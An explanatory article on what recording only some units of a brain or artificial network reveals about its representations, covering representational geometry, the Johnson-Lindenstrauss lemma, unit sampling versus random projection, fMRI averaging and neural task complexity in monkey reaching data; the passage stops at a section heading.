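# What observing only some of a network's units can and cannot reveal about its representations

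## What does it mean to observe a network partially?

A neural network consists of many simple units whose joint activity represents whatever the network is processing. In a brain, the units are neurons. In an artificial network, the kind of program behind today's language and image models, they are numbers that the program computes at each stage. Observing a network partially means measuring some of its units and drawing conclusions about all of them. Neuroscientists generally have to do this because their instruments reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a mammal's brain. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every number in it, but they often examine only some because a large model has so many.

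Neuroscientists will be limited to partial recordings of large brain circuits for a long time. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) estimated that the mammalian circuits controlling complex behaviour contain roughly a million to a billion neurons. The number that experimenters could record at once was doubling about every 7.4 years, and at that pace, recording a full circuit was more than a century away. Yet recordings of a few hundred neurons had already produced coherent accounts of what circuits were doing. In these accounts, a small number of shared patterns explained most of the activity. Gao and Ganguli asked why anyone should trust these accounts, and whether they would change if experimenters recorded more neurons.

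The same mathematics applies to brains and artificial networks. A *unit* is one neuron of a brain, or one coordinate of the activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer of an artificial network produces. An experimenter presents P inputs, such as images or sentences, and records how active each unit is for each input in an *activation matrix*, with one row per input and one column per unit. The matrix has N columns for the whole network and m columns for a sample of its units.

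### Activity patterns as points

This invented activation matrix has four inputs and six units.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Each row is an activity pattern, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of their squared differences in each unit. A and C differ by 3 in each of the first five units, so the distance between them is √45, or about 6.71. A and B differ only in unit 6, by 6, so the distance between them is 6.

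*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) defines the *representational geometry* as the full set of these pairwise distances. Another way to store it is the *Gram matrix*, a P by P table of inner products, each computed by multiplying two patterns unit by unit and adding the results. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their inner products with themselves, minus twice their inner product with each other. For A and B that is 51 + 87 − 2 × 51 = 36. The distances in turn determine the *centred* Gram matrix, which is computed after subtracting each unit's average over the inputs.

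Now suppose that one unit escapes observation. Five units contribute fewer squares than six, so a fair comparison multiplies the sample's distances by √(6/5).

| Pairs | All six units | Without unit 1 | Without unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 6.00 | 6.57 | 0 |
| A–C, B–D | 6.71 | 6.57 | 7.35 |
| A–D, B–C | 9.00 | 9.30 | 7.35 |

Losing any one of units 1 to 5 changes the distances by the same amounts, none more than 10 percent. Without unit 6, A becomes indistinguishable from B, and C from D. An observer could not tell from the remaining five columns that this had happened.

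### Counting dimensions

Four points in a six-dimensional space need not use all six dimensions. The number they use is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, an N by N table of how each pair of units varies together across the inputs. The eigenvectors of this matrix, called *principal components*, are axes at right angles to one another. The first points in the direction where the patterns vary most, and each later one points where they vary most among the remaining directions. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. For the four points here, two eigenvalues are nonzero. One is 11.25, on an axis that weights units 1 to 5 equally apart from their signs, and the other is 9, on an axis that is unit 6 alone.

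The *participation ratio* turns a list of eigenvalues λ into a soft count of dimensions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Many researchers prefer it to a strict count because one extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the strict count by one but hardly changes the ratio (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*). For the six units above, the ratio is 1.98. It is exactly 2 without unit 1 and drops to 1 without unit 6.

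Two populations can have the same participation ratio but differently shaped activity, though. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues give the example of populations with eigenvalues {7, 7, 1} and {9, 3, 3}. In both, the eigenvalues sum to 15 and their squares sum to 99, so the participation ratio is 225/99 = 25/11, about 2.27. The first cloud of points is a thick pancake, equally wide in two directions. The second is closer to a cigar, with 60 percent of its variance along one axis. Capturing 90 percent of the variance takes two components for the first population and three for the second.

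*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) calls the result of that count the embedding dimension, usually with a threshold of 80 percent. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded units, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify where on the surface a pattern lies. A bent ring, for example, may extend into many dimensions, but one angle is enough to locate any point on it. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) cites recordings of grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position, with more than 100 ambient dimensions and about six embedding dimensions. Their intrinsic dimension is two, because the activity lies on the surface of a doughnut. The participation ratio measures embedding dimension and does not detect this doughnut shape.

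### Four kinds of partial observation

In the simplest case, the observer sees only m of the N units, drawn at random. Most of the theory assumes this, including that of Chun and colleagues, who treat a recording as a random block of a much larger activation matrix. Random sampling still produces errors, but they can be calculated. For example, three units drawn at random from the six above leave out unit 6 half of the time.

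Experimenters rarely record from a random sample of neurons. A conventional electrode isolates a neuron by its electrical spikes, so experimenters tend to look for cells with large spikes and high firing rates. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, avoided this bias by using a glass pipette that attaches to a cell whether or not it fires. In awake rats, they found that a sound typically drove fewer than 5 percent of neurons above 20 spikes per second at any instant. The 23 most active of 145 neurons produced half of all the spontaneous spikes, so a search for active cells would oversample them. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared electrodes with imaging in mouse visual cortex and concluded that neither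 gives a complete, unbiased view of the population. Imaging every neuron in one brain region still selects neurons by location, and inspecting only the most active units of a language model selects units by activity.

In a *random projection*, by contrast, the observer records m weighted sums, each taken over all N units with random weights. Every sum therefore includes a contribution from unit 6, which is why a modest number of sums preserves distances with high probability whatever the patterns look like. But computing even one sum requires access to every unit, so for someone who can see only some of the units, a random projection can serve only as a model of their situation. Gao and Ganguli use it this way, under the heading "Physiology as Random Projection", on the condition that the activity is randomly oriented relative to the axes of single neurons. The six-unit example breaks that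 condition because one of its principal components coincides with a unit. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, write that distances are approximately preserved whether one takes randomly weighted averages or selects dimensions at random. For selection, that claim is too strong without some condition on how the differences between patterns are spread over the units.

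Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) gives *local averages*. It measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which pools tens or hundreds of thousands of neighbouring neurons. Every neuron in the region may contribute, but the responses of neighbours with opposite preferences cancel. If we average the example's units in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6), the first two averages are 2.5 for every input, and the third is 1.5, 4.5, 0 and 3 for the four inputs. A and D were 9 apart before averaging, among the most distant pairs, and are now as close as any other pair.

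Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen tested how much this matters by treating AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as if it were a brain. They simulated noisy voxels, which average over units, from each of five layers and checked which layer's true geometry matched the voxels best. For two of the five, the best match was the wrong layer. Separate noise-free samples of 500 voxels still gave almost identical geometries, so agreement between samples was not evidence that they matched the geometry of the underlying units. When the analysis included a model of the averaging, it identified the right layer every time.

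### Features, and the inputs that reveal them

Researchers often want to know what a network represents as well as how its patterns are arranged. The usual word for one such item is *feature*, and its meaning varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The working model is usually a direction. In the notation of *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a layer's activity for input x is a sum over features,

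a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

where the vector φᵢ gives each unit's share in feature i and the number fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present in that input.

An observer can miss a feature in two ways, one for each factor. A *concentrated feature* has a φ with only a few large entries, so a sample of units may contain none of them. A *rare feature* has an f that is zero for nearly all inputs, so even an observer who records every unit may never present an input that activates it. Neither property implies the other. The distinction between A and B above is concentrated but not rare, because half of the inputs activate it. But if the observer presents only A and C, unit 6 is zero both times and appears to be inactive. Hromádka and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in rats. Half of the neurons they tested responded to none of their sounds, and they acknowledged that each might fire strongly for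 some other sound.

Neuroscience has two related measures. Lifetime sparseness describes how selectively one unit responds across many stimuli, and population sparseness describes how small a share of the units responds to one stimulus. But both describe responses, and a stimulus may activate many features at once.

Recording more units therefore helps with concentrated features, and presenting more inputs helps with rare ones. In artificial networks, we can record every unit but still can't present every possible input. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Centered Kernel Distance* that nobody can show a model every natural image, and that brain recordings also miss neurons and vary from trial to trial.

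The likelihood of concentration depends on the part of the network. Barez and colleagues distinguish two cases. In some layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes meaningful. In the *residual stream*, the running total to which a language model's layers add their outputs, no operation singles out the unit axes, so a feature may point in any direction. Neurons are more like the first case because each has its own nonlinear response. A layer can also represent more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap (*superposition*).

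### What an observer may want to recover

Someone with a sample of units may want the distances between activity patterns, the dimensionality, the similarity to another network, the information a decoder could extract, a list of the features, or the mechanism that produces the activity. The first four come from the centred Gram matrix. The distances can be computed from this matrix, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor that cancels in the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality. For P inputs, the matrix is P by P however many units a network has, so similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) can compare two networks of different sizes. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the distances determine how well a decoder can tell any two inputs apart, provided that the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend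 on the input.

Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, and of the operations on them, that together produce a behaviour. They describe it as a circuit of components with information flowing between them. An activation matrix does not include connections, so even a complete one does not determine the mechanism.

The inventory of features also needs more than distances. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that rotating the cloud of points leaves every distance unchanged but alters what each unit responds to, so an observer cannot tell from the geometry whether a distinction depends on a few neurons or on many. The four inputs above could have the same distances with the difference between A and B spread evenly over all six units. In one such arrangement, losing any single unit would change no distance by more than about 11 percent. An observer who knew the geometry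 perfectly would still not know which of the two networks it came from, or whether a sample of that network's units would have been enough to recover the geometry.

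## How can a few measurements preserve the distances among many activity patterns?

Taking m measurements of a network with N units maps each activity pattern from a point in N dimensions to a point in m dimensions. In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that this mapping can nearly preserve the distances among any finite set of points if the measurements are random projections and m is large enough. The necessary m depends on the number of points and the tolerable error, but not on N. Gao and Ganguli's case for trusting small neural recordings relies on this result, the *Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*. But a recording samples individual units, and the lemma covers unit sampling only under a further condition.

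### The lemma and its proof

Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, gave a short proof with an explicit constant. Take any P points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

m ≥ 4 ln P / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then some linear map f into m dimensions satisfies, for every pair of points x and y,

(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖²

Here ln is the natural logarithm and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. One can find such a map by projecting the points onto a random m-dimensional subspace and multiplying all lengths by √(N/m).

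Pictures in two dimensions make this look impossible. *Faster Dimension Reduction*, by Ailon and Chazelle, gives the example of an equilateral triangle projected onto a line. The three corners land in a row on any line, so the longest of the three distances is at least twice the shortest. Each side has the right length on average over all lines, but its length varies too much from one line to another. The proof shows how fast this variability shrinks as m grows.

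Two patterns x and y differ by the vector d = x − y. If each unit gets an independent random weight aᵢ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted sum of the differences is z = Σ aᵢdᵢ. The average of z² over all possible draws is Σdᵢ², the squared distance, because the products of different weights average to zero. A single z² is a poor estimate, with a standard deviation √2 times the squared distance. But the mean of m independent ones has a relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the true value) of only 2/m, a formula that Li, Church and Hastie use as their benchmark in *Conditional Random Sampling*. Because the sums are linear, subtracting one pattern's sums from another's gives the sums for their difference, so the observer doesn't have to choose the pairs in advance.

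The lemma covers all pairs at once, and 1,000 patterns form 499,500 pairs, so a small variance for one pair is not enough. Using only the variance, the best general bound on the chance that a pair misses a 20 percent tolerance is 50/m. We would need about 25 million measurements for the sum of these bounds over all pairs to fall below one. Dasgupta and Gupta show that the true chance falls exponentially as m grows. The estimate exceeds (1 + ε) times the squared distance with probability at most exp(−m(ε²/2 − ε³/3)/2), and falls below (1 − ε) times it with probability at most exp(−mε²/4).

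The last step uses the *union bound*, which says that the probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the pairs' separate failure probabilities, even if the failures depend on one another. With m as in the lemma, each pair fails with probability at most 2/P². There are P(P − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum is at most 1 − 1/P. The probability that no pair fails is therefore at least 1/P, which proves that a suitable map exists. The logarithm in the formula comes from this step, because the number of pairs grows like P² while each pair's chance of failure shrinks exponentially in m.

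To keep the squared distances among 1,000 patterns within 20 percent of their true values, the formula gives m ≈ 1,600, whether N is ten thousand or ten billion. (If N is below 1,600, the observer could read every unit instead.) The distances themselves are then off by at most about 11 percent. The error for a typical pair is much smaller, since its estimated squared distance has a relative standard deviation of 3.5 percent. A million patterns would need about 3,200 measurements, twice as many, but halving the tolerance to 10 percent for 1,000 patterns would take about 5,900.

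The proof guarantees that a single draw succeeds with probability at least 1/P, here one in a thousand. This figure is so low mostly because the proof uses a loose bound. Keeping the two tail bounds separate raises the guaranteed probability to nearly one half at 1,600 measurements, and about 2,050 measurements are enough for 99 percent. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes more generally that slightly increasing the number of measurements gives high confidence of success on the first draw.

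The figure of 1,600 is sufficient but not necessary. In *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, Rojo and Nguyen (2010) cut the required number by 13 to 30 percent by working directly with the distribution of the projected distances. Nobody can cut it much further for every set of points, though. Dasgupta and Gupta cite Noga Alon's proof that points at nearly equal distances from one another need on the order of ln P / (ε² ln(1/ε)) dimensions.

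### From separate points to curved surfaces

A network's activity often varies continuously, for instance with the position of an arm. The possible patterns form a smooth surface, or *manifold*, with infinitely many pairs of points, so a union bound over all pairs gives no guarantee. But neighbouring pairs have nearly parallel difference vectors and therefore nearly equal errors. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, use this fact by dividing the surface into small cells. If two points lie in different cells, their difference is close to the difference between the cells' centres. If they lie in the same cell, their difference is nearly parallel to the plane tangent to the surface there. About (12/ε)^K directions are enough to approximate every direction in a K-dimensional plane. It is therefore enough to apply the lemma to a finite list of differences,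 at a slightly stricter tolerance.

Richard Baraniuk and Michael Wakin proved a theorem of this kind in 2009. *Approximation of Points on Low-Dimensional Manifolds Via Random Linear Projections* (2012) summarizes their result as requiring on the order of K log N projections for a K-dimensional surface in N dimensions. The observer can choose these projections without knowing the surface's shape, though the exact number needed also depends on the surface's extent and on how closely it bends back towards itself. Kenneth Clarkson's 2008 version uses the surface's average curvature instead of its maximum and removes the dependence on N, but does not calculate its constants.

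Knowing the surface on which the activity patterns lie can reduce the number of measurements needed. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) points out that for a flat K-dimensional surface, the first K principal components preserve every distance exactly. Random projections need more than K measurements, but they work without prior knowledge of the surface.

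Lahiri and colleagues wanted to know how many projections are needed in practice. They generated smooth random surfaces, mostly in 1,000 dimensions, applied 100 random projections to each, and recorded the worst error over all pairs of points. To keep that error below ε in 95 percent of cases, the surfaces needed roughly

m ≈ (1.2 ln V + 2.5K) / ε²

projections. V is the volume of the surface in units of the distance over which activity stays correlated, so it counts roughly how many patches vary independently. The ε here refers to distances, not squared distances.

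The simulations and the proofs give very different numbers. For a curve (K = 1) that is ten correlation lengths long, in 1,000 dimensions, with distances preserved to within 20 percent, the simulated formula gives about 130 projections. Lahiri and colleagues' own theoretical bound gives about 7,000, and their deliberately low estimate of Baraniuk and Wakin's bound gives more than a million. Both bounds exceed the 1,000 dimensions available, so neither is useful here. The theorems establish how the requirement grows with K and V, but an experimenter who needs an actual number has to use simulations or data. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues used data in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, testing the theory on recordings from reaching monkeys.

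The coordinates of the simulated surfaces also all vary independently and by the same amount, so reading m coordinates would work as well as taking m random projections. In a real network, some differences may be confined to a few units.

### Sampling whole units

Suppose the observer reads m units chosen at random, adds up the squared differences dᵢ² between two patterns, and multiplies by N/m. The result is correct on average, as with a random projection. Its variability depends on how unequal the squared differences are across units. Sampling theory gives the variance of a mean of m values drawn without replacement from N:

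σ²/m × (N − m)/(N − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the dᵢ² across all N units. To turn this into a relative variance, divide it by the square of their mean, Σd²/N. The result is

relative variance = (κ − 1)/m × (N − m)/(N − 1), with κ = N Σd⁴ / (Σd²)²

Li and colleagues derive an equivalent expression for sampled coordinates, except that it omits the factor (N − m)/(N − 1). This factor is close to 1 for small samples and zero when the observer reads every unit.

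The *concentration* κ measures how unevenly the units share the difference. If s of the N units share it equally, κ is N/s, so it is 1 when all the units contribute equally and N when only one contributes. In the six-unit example from the previous section, κ is 1.2 for inputs A and C, which differ equally in five units, and 6 for A and B, which differ only in unit 6.

For a layer of 4,096 units, the formula gives these errors in the squared distance:

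| How the units share the difference | κ | Relative standard deviation with 400 units | Units needed for 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All, with sizes on a bell curve | 3 | 7% | 190 |
| 400 units equally | 10 | 14% | 750 |
| 100 units equally | 41 | 30% | 2,020 |
| 10 units equally | 410 | 96% | 3,720 |
| One unit alone | 4,096 | 304% | 4,060 |

Random projections with bell-curve weights would need 200 measurements in every row to bring the standard deviation of the estimated squared distance down to 10 percent of the true value. Sampling units does better in the first two rows and much worse in the rest. In the last row, even the standard deviation describes the error poorly, because no sample of 400 units gives a roughly correct estimate. About nine in ten samples miss the crucial unit and put the two patterns at distance zero, while the rest include it and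 overestimate the squared distance tenfold.

The second row connects unit sampling to random projection. If a difference vector points in a random direction, its κ averages almost exactly 3, and the variance of unit sampling equals that of projection onto a random subspace. Dasgupta and Gupta use this equivalence in their proof, where they keep the first m coordinates of a random vector instead of projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace. A random projection is therefore a random rotation followed by unit sampling. Gao and Ganguli's condition of random orientation is equivalent to assuming that the brain's activity patterns are already randomly rotated.

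There are reasons to doubt that it has. Kriegeskorte and Wei observe that neurons have a limited range of responses, so the possible patterns fill a box, and a cloud of points may fit into the box in some orientations but not in others. Sparse activity, such as Hromádka and colleagues recorded in rats, also raises κ. If two sounds evoke different responses in only a tenth of the units, and those differences follow a bell curve, κ is about 30. In a population of 4,096, the observer would then need about 1,700 units to get within 10 percent, compared with 190 when every unit takes part.

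Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, are more optimistic. In the theories of wide networks that they review, neurons are statistically interchangeable and the similarity between two patterns is an average over all neurons. Any sufficiently large group of neurons should then give nearly the same value, and an experimenter could even record different neurons on different days. They add that interchangeability must not fail too badly, but the average must also not depend on a few extreme values. If only one unit carries a difference, and every unit is equally likely to be that one, the units are interchangeable but κ is still N.

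### When the guarantee carries over

The lemma's guarantee holds for any P points, even if they are chosen by an adversary who knows that the observer will use random projections, as long as the adversary doesn't know the weights. Sampling units gives no such guarantee, because the adversary can make two patterns differ in only one unit. Choosing the units at random offers little protection, since most random samples leave that unit out.

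Unit sampling therefore has the same guarantee only if κ is small for every pair of patterns that matters. A small average is not enough. Four of the six pairs in the earlier example have a κ below 1.6, and yet losing unit 6 makes A indistinguishable from B. To cover all pairs at once, the observer also needs tails that shrink exponentially. A standard result, Bernstein's inequality, bounds the chance that a pair misses its tolerance by

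2 exp( −mε² / (2(κ − 1) + 2με/3) )

where μ is the largest squared difference in any one unit divided by the average over units. If κ and μ are moderate for all pairs, the union bound works as before and m again needs to grow only with ln P. Otherwise κ or μ multiplies the requirement, and it can easily exceed the number of units in the network.

Li and colleagues saw the effect of uneven differences in data. Their method stores some of each data point's nonzero entries and uses them to reconstruct a random sample of coordinates for any pair of points. It estimated distances better than random projections did on two collections of text documents, where only about 1 percent of the entries were nonzero. On a set of images, random projections did considerably better unless Li and colleagues' method also used each vector's known length. The images had more nonzero entries, which made storing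 only nonzero entries less effective, and more extreme values, which raise κ. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes, but both fit the formula.

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when trying to make random projections faster. A projection takes less time to compute if most of its weights are zero, and Dimitris Achlioptas's version still works with two-thirds of the weights zero on average. Ailon and Chazelle explain why the weights can't be made much sparser if the projection has to work for all inputs. If both the weights and the difference vector are mostly zero, their nonzero entries may not overlap, and then the weighted sum is zero. Unit sampling is the extreme case, with a single nonzero weight per measurement.

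Ailon and Chazelle solved this by flipping the signs of the coordinates at random and applying a fast relative of the Fourier transform before projecting. This leaves all distances unchanged but spreads any concentrated difference over many coordinates, so sparse weights are then unlikely to miss it. Someone who studies an artificial network could do the same with a complete activation vector and store only a few of the resulting numbers. A neuroscientist can't do this with an electrode recording, because the mixing has to happen before any neurons are left out.

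### Averages over neighbours

Local averages can lose a difference between patterns even when κ is 1, because opposite responses cancel within a voxel. Suppose the difference between two patterns alternates between +1 and −1 along a row of units. Any single unit then gives the exact distance after rescaling, and a random projection recovers it with the usual relative variance of 2/m. But every voxel that averages an even number of neighbouring units shows a difference of zero, so recording more of these voxels doesn't help.

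Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen construct an example from the visual cortex in which averaging makes the most different activity patterns look the most similar. Neurons there respond to edges at particular orientations, and neighbouring neurons respond to the same location in the visual field but may prefer different orientations. The stimuli are discs with horizontal or vertical bars in the left half, the right half, or both. The neurons' responses differ most between two stimuli that have bars in both halves, with opposite orientations in each half. Voxels pool neurons with different preferences and retain mainly where the bars are, so their responses to these two stimuli are the most similar. Over this stimulus set, the distances from voxels should correlate negatively with the distances from neurons. They chose the stimuli as a worst case, and other stimuli would show a smaller effect.

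Even voxels that pooled neurons at random would distort distances somewhat, because they give every neuron a positive weight. According to *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, such averaging stretches the geometry along the direction in which all neurons change together. Two faces that differ in the total activity they evoke then look too far apart relative to two faces that evoke the same total activity in different neurons. A random projection avoids this by using positive and negative weights equally often.

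### What follows from preserved distances

Many methods of data analysis use only the distances between data points. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) lists nearest-neighbour search, clustering and kernel methods, and concludes that they can run on projected data with little loss of accuracy. How much accuracy they lose depends on how close the distances being compared are to each other. If projection changes each squared distance by at most 20 percent, two distances can change order only if the larger is less than √(1.2/0.8), or about 1.22, times the smaller. A pattern's nearest neighbour therefore stays nearest if every other pattern is at least 1.22 times as far away. Clusters stay separate if the smallest distance between clusters is at least 1.22 times the largest distance within one.

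A similar argument applies to a linear decoder, which sorts patterns into two classes by a weighted sum of their activity. Scale all patterns to length 1, and let w be a vector of decoder weights, also of length 1, whose inner product with every pattern is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other. The number γ is the *margin*. Now use the identity

w·x = (‖w + x‖² − ‖w − x‖²) / 4

If the measurements preserve the squared lengths of w + x and w − x within a fraction ε, the inner product changes by at most ε, because the two squared lengths add up to 4. A decoder that uses only the measurements can therefore still separate the classes if the margin is larger than ε. For unit sampling, this requires κ to be small for both w + x and w − x. If the classes differ in only one unit, a decoder can't separate them using a sample that omits that unit. If the measurements preserve the distances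 among all patterns with few active features, those patterns can be reconstructed from the measurements, which is how compressed sensing works.

Distances reveal little about what any single unit responds to. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues illustrate this with a model of *representational drift*, the gradual change of neural responses while behaviour stays the same. Each neuron in the model responds to particular positions in space, and these preferences change greatly over time, yet the similarity between the population's patterns for any two positions stays nearly constant. An observer who tracked only the distances would hardly notice the change, even though someone following a single neuron might conclude that the representation had been lost.

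Large differences between patterns can also obscure small ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was a simple linear function and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on inputs it had not seen in training. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. Suppose that a change in the easy property adds 10 to the squared distance between two patterns and a change in the hard property adds 1. The squared distance is then 11 for patterns that differ in both properties and 10 for patterns that differ only in the easy one, so a 20 percent error can reverse which pair appears farther apart.

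The lemma still holds here. Two patterns that differ only in the hard property have a squared distance of 1, and a random projection keeps that within 20 percent as well. But the large distances dominate most analyses of the whole set. Lampinen and colleagues saw this even with exact distances, computed from every unit in the layer. When they compared networks by these distances, the network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property.

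## How many neurons must be recorded to recover the geometry of a task?

A monkey's reach towards a target takes about 600 milliseconds, and the activity of its motor cortex, the brain area that controls voluntary movement, changes gradually during that time. From these two facts, Gao and colleagues calculated how many dimensions the activity can occupy and how many neurons an experimenter has to record to recover its shape. Their theory describes each neuron's firing rate averaged over many repetitions of each movement. The averages for all neurons at one moment form an activity pattern, and the patterns trace a curve as the movement unfolds.

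### Neural task complexity

The curve can turn only so fast, because patterns a few milliseconds apart are almost identical. Patterns become clearly different only when they are separated by a typical interval τ, the correlation time. The curve can therefore enter a new dimension about once every τ, and the number of dimensions it can enter during a movement of duration T is proportional to T/τ. In the reaching data, the correlation between patterns fell off with the time between them roughly as a bell curve. If τ is the lag at which the correlation has dropped to 37 percent of its peak, the constant of proportionality is √(2/π), or about 0.8.

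The direction of the reach is another parameter of the task. Activity changes gradually with direction too, over a typical angle Δ that is roughly the width of a single neuron's preferred range. A full circle is 2π radians, so at any fixed moment the patterns for all directions can explore about 0.8 × 2π/Δ dimensions. The number of dimensions is largest if time and direction contribute independently, in which case the two limits multiply. For a task with K parameters, Gao and colleagues call this product the *neural task complexity* (NTC):

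NTC = C × (L₁ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × … × λ_K)

Here L is the range of each parameter and λ is the distance along it over which activity stays correlated. For bell-curve correlations, C is (2/π)^(K/2), so the complexity of reaching in all directions is 4T/(τΔ).

To prove that the participation ratio can't exceed the NTC, Gao and colleagues compute it from the centred Gram matrix G, which contains the similarity of every pair of patterns:

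PR = (Σ Gₐₐ)² / Σ Gₐᵦ²

The numerator depends only on the diagonal, but the denominator adds up the squares of all entries. They then remove structure from the matrix in steps. They replace all entries for the same time lag by their average, which can only lower the sum of squares. They set correlations between distant moments to zero, and they replace the joint dependence on time and direction by a product of separate ones. None of these steps changes the numerator or raises the denominator, so the ratio can only go up. In the end, the matrix describes activity that has a limited extent and a certain smoothness but no other structure, and its participation ratio is the NTC. Since m neurons can't span more than m dimensions either, the measured dimensionality D satisfies

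D ≤ min(m, NTC)

The short formula for the NTC assumes that T is much longer than τ. In the reaching experiment, T is only four to five times τ, a range where Gao and colleagues found that the formula gives slightly too low a number. For one of their monkeys, integrating the bell curve over 600 milliseconds gives 4.1 dimensions for time instead of 3.8, which would raise the overall limit from 10.5 to about 11.4. The limit is therefore accurate to perhaps 10 percent, which is enough when the number of recorded neurons is several times the limit.

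### What limits the measured dimensionality?

Comparing D with both limits helps explain why it is low. If D is close to the number of recorded neurons and far below the NTC, recording more neurons would probably reveal more dimensions. If D is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons, recording more neurons won't help, and the experimenter needs a more complex task to see richer activity. If D is far below both, the circuit must be confining the activity in a way that smoothness doesn't explain.

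Gao and colleagues built an artificial network of 400 neurons whose circuitry confines its activity. Signals passed rapidly along a chain of activity patterns and grew stronger at each step, so the patterns near the end of the chain dominated the variance. The activity changed quickly, which gave an NTC of about 102, but its dimensionality was only 40. A network's dimensionality can therefore fall below its NTC even when enough neurons are recorded.

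For real data, they used recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. They subtracted each neuron's average over the eight directions from its activity, so activity common to all reaches doesn't count towards the dimensionality.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Duration T | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation time τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle Δ | 1.82 rad | 1.91 rad |
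| NTC = 4T/(τΔ) | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

In both monkeys, the task limited dimensionality much more than the number of neurons did. Gao and colleagues predicted that even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 in monkey H and 8.6 in monkey G, provided that the other neurons resemble the recorded ones. They concluded that the activity was as high-dimensional as the task and the activity's own smoothness allowed. This somewhat overstates the result, since dimensionality reached 68 percent of that limit in monkey H and only 53 percent in monkey G. Part of monkey G's shortfall may come from the small recording. In their simulations, the measured dimensionality levelled off only when there were around ten times as many neurons as dimensions, and the 42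 neurons recorded in monkey G are about five times 8.6.

They tested two predictions by cutting down the data. Dimensionality fell in proportion to T/τ when they used shorter segments of a reach, as it should if the task is the constraint. It hardly changed when they discarded two-thirds of monkey H's neurons or half of monkey G's. But this was an easy test, because they checked only one direction or one moment at a time. The activity then had at most about four dimensions, and even the smallest subset contained 21 neurons.

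The NTC also can't be calculated from the task alone, because the correlation lengths are measured from neural activity. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, trained two monkeys to push on a fixed handle so that the force followed a moving target. This is physically simpler than reaching, because the arm doesn't move and the force has only one direction. Yet explaining 90 percent of the variance in motor cortex required more than 75 principal components, compared with the 10 to 12 dimensions often estimated for reaching.

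This result is consistent with the bound. The task had about a dozen force profiles, one of which took four seconds per cycle. At monkey H's correlation time, four seconds allow about 25 dimensions, so a dozen unrelated profiles of that length would allow about 300. The result does show that a task can look simple to an experimenter but have a high NTC. Amematsro and colleagues considered about 100 neurons too few for such activity and recorded 1,257 in one monkey and 864 in the other.

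Gao and colleagues' argument also led others to use richer stimuli. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli's 2015 talk on the theory prompted Kenneth Harris and his collaborators to record about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while showing the animals thousands of images.

### The number of neurons needed for accurate distances

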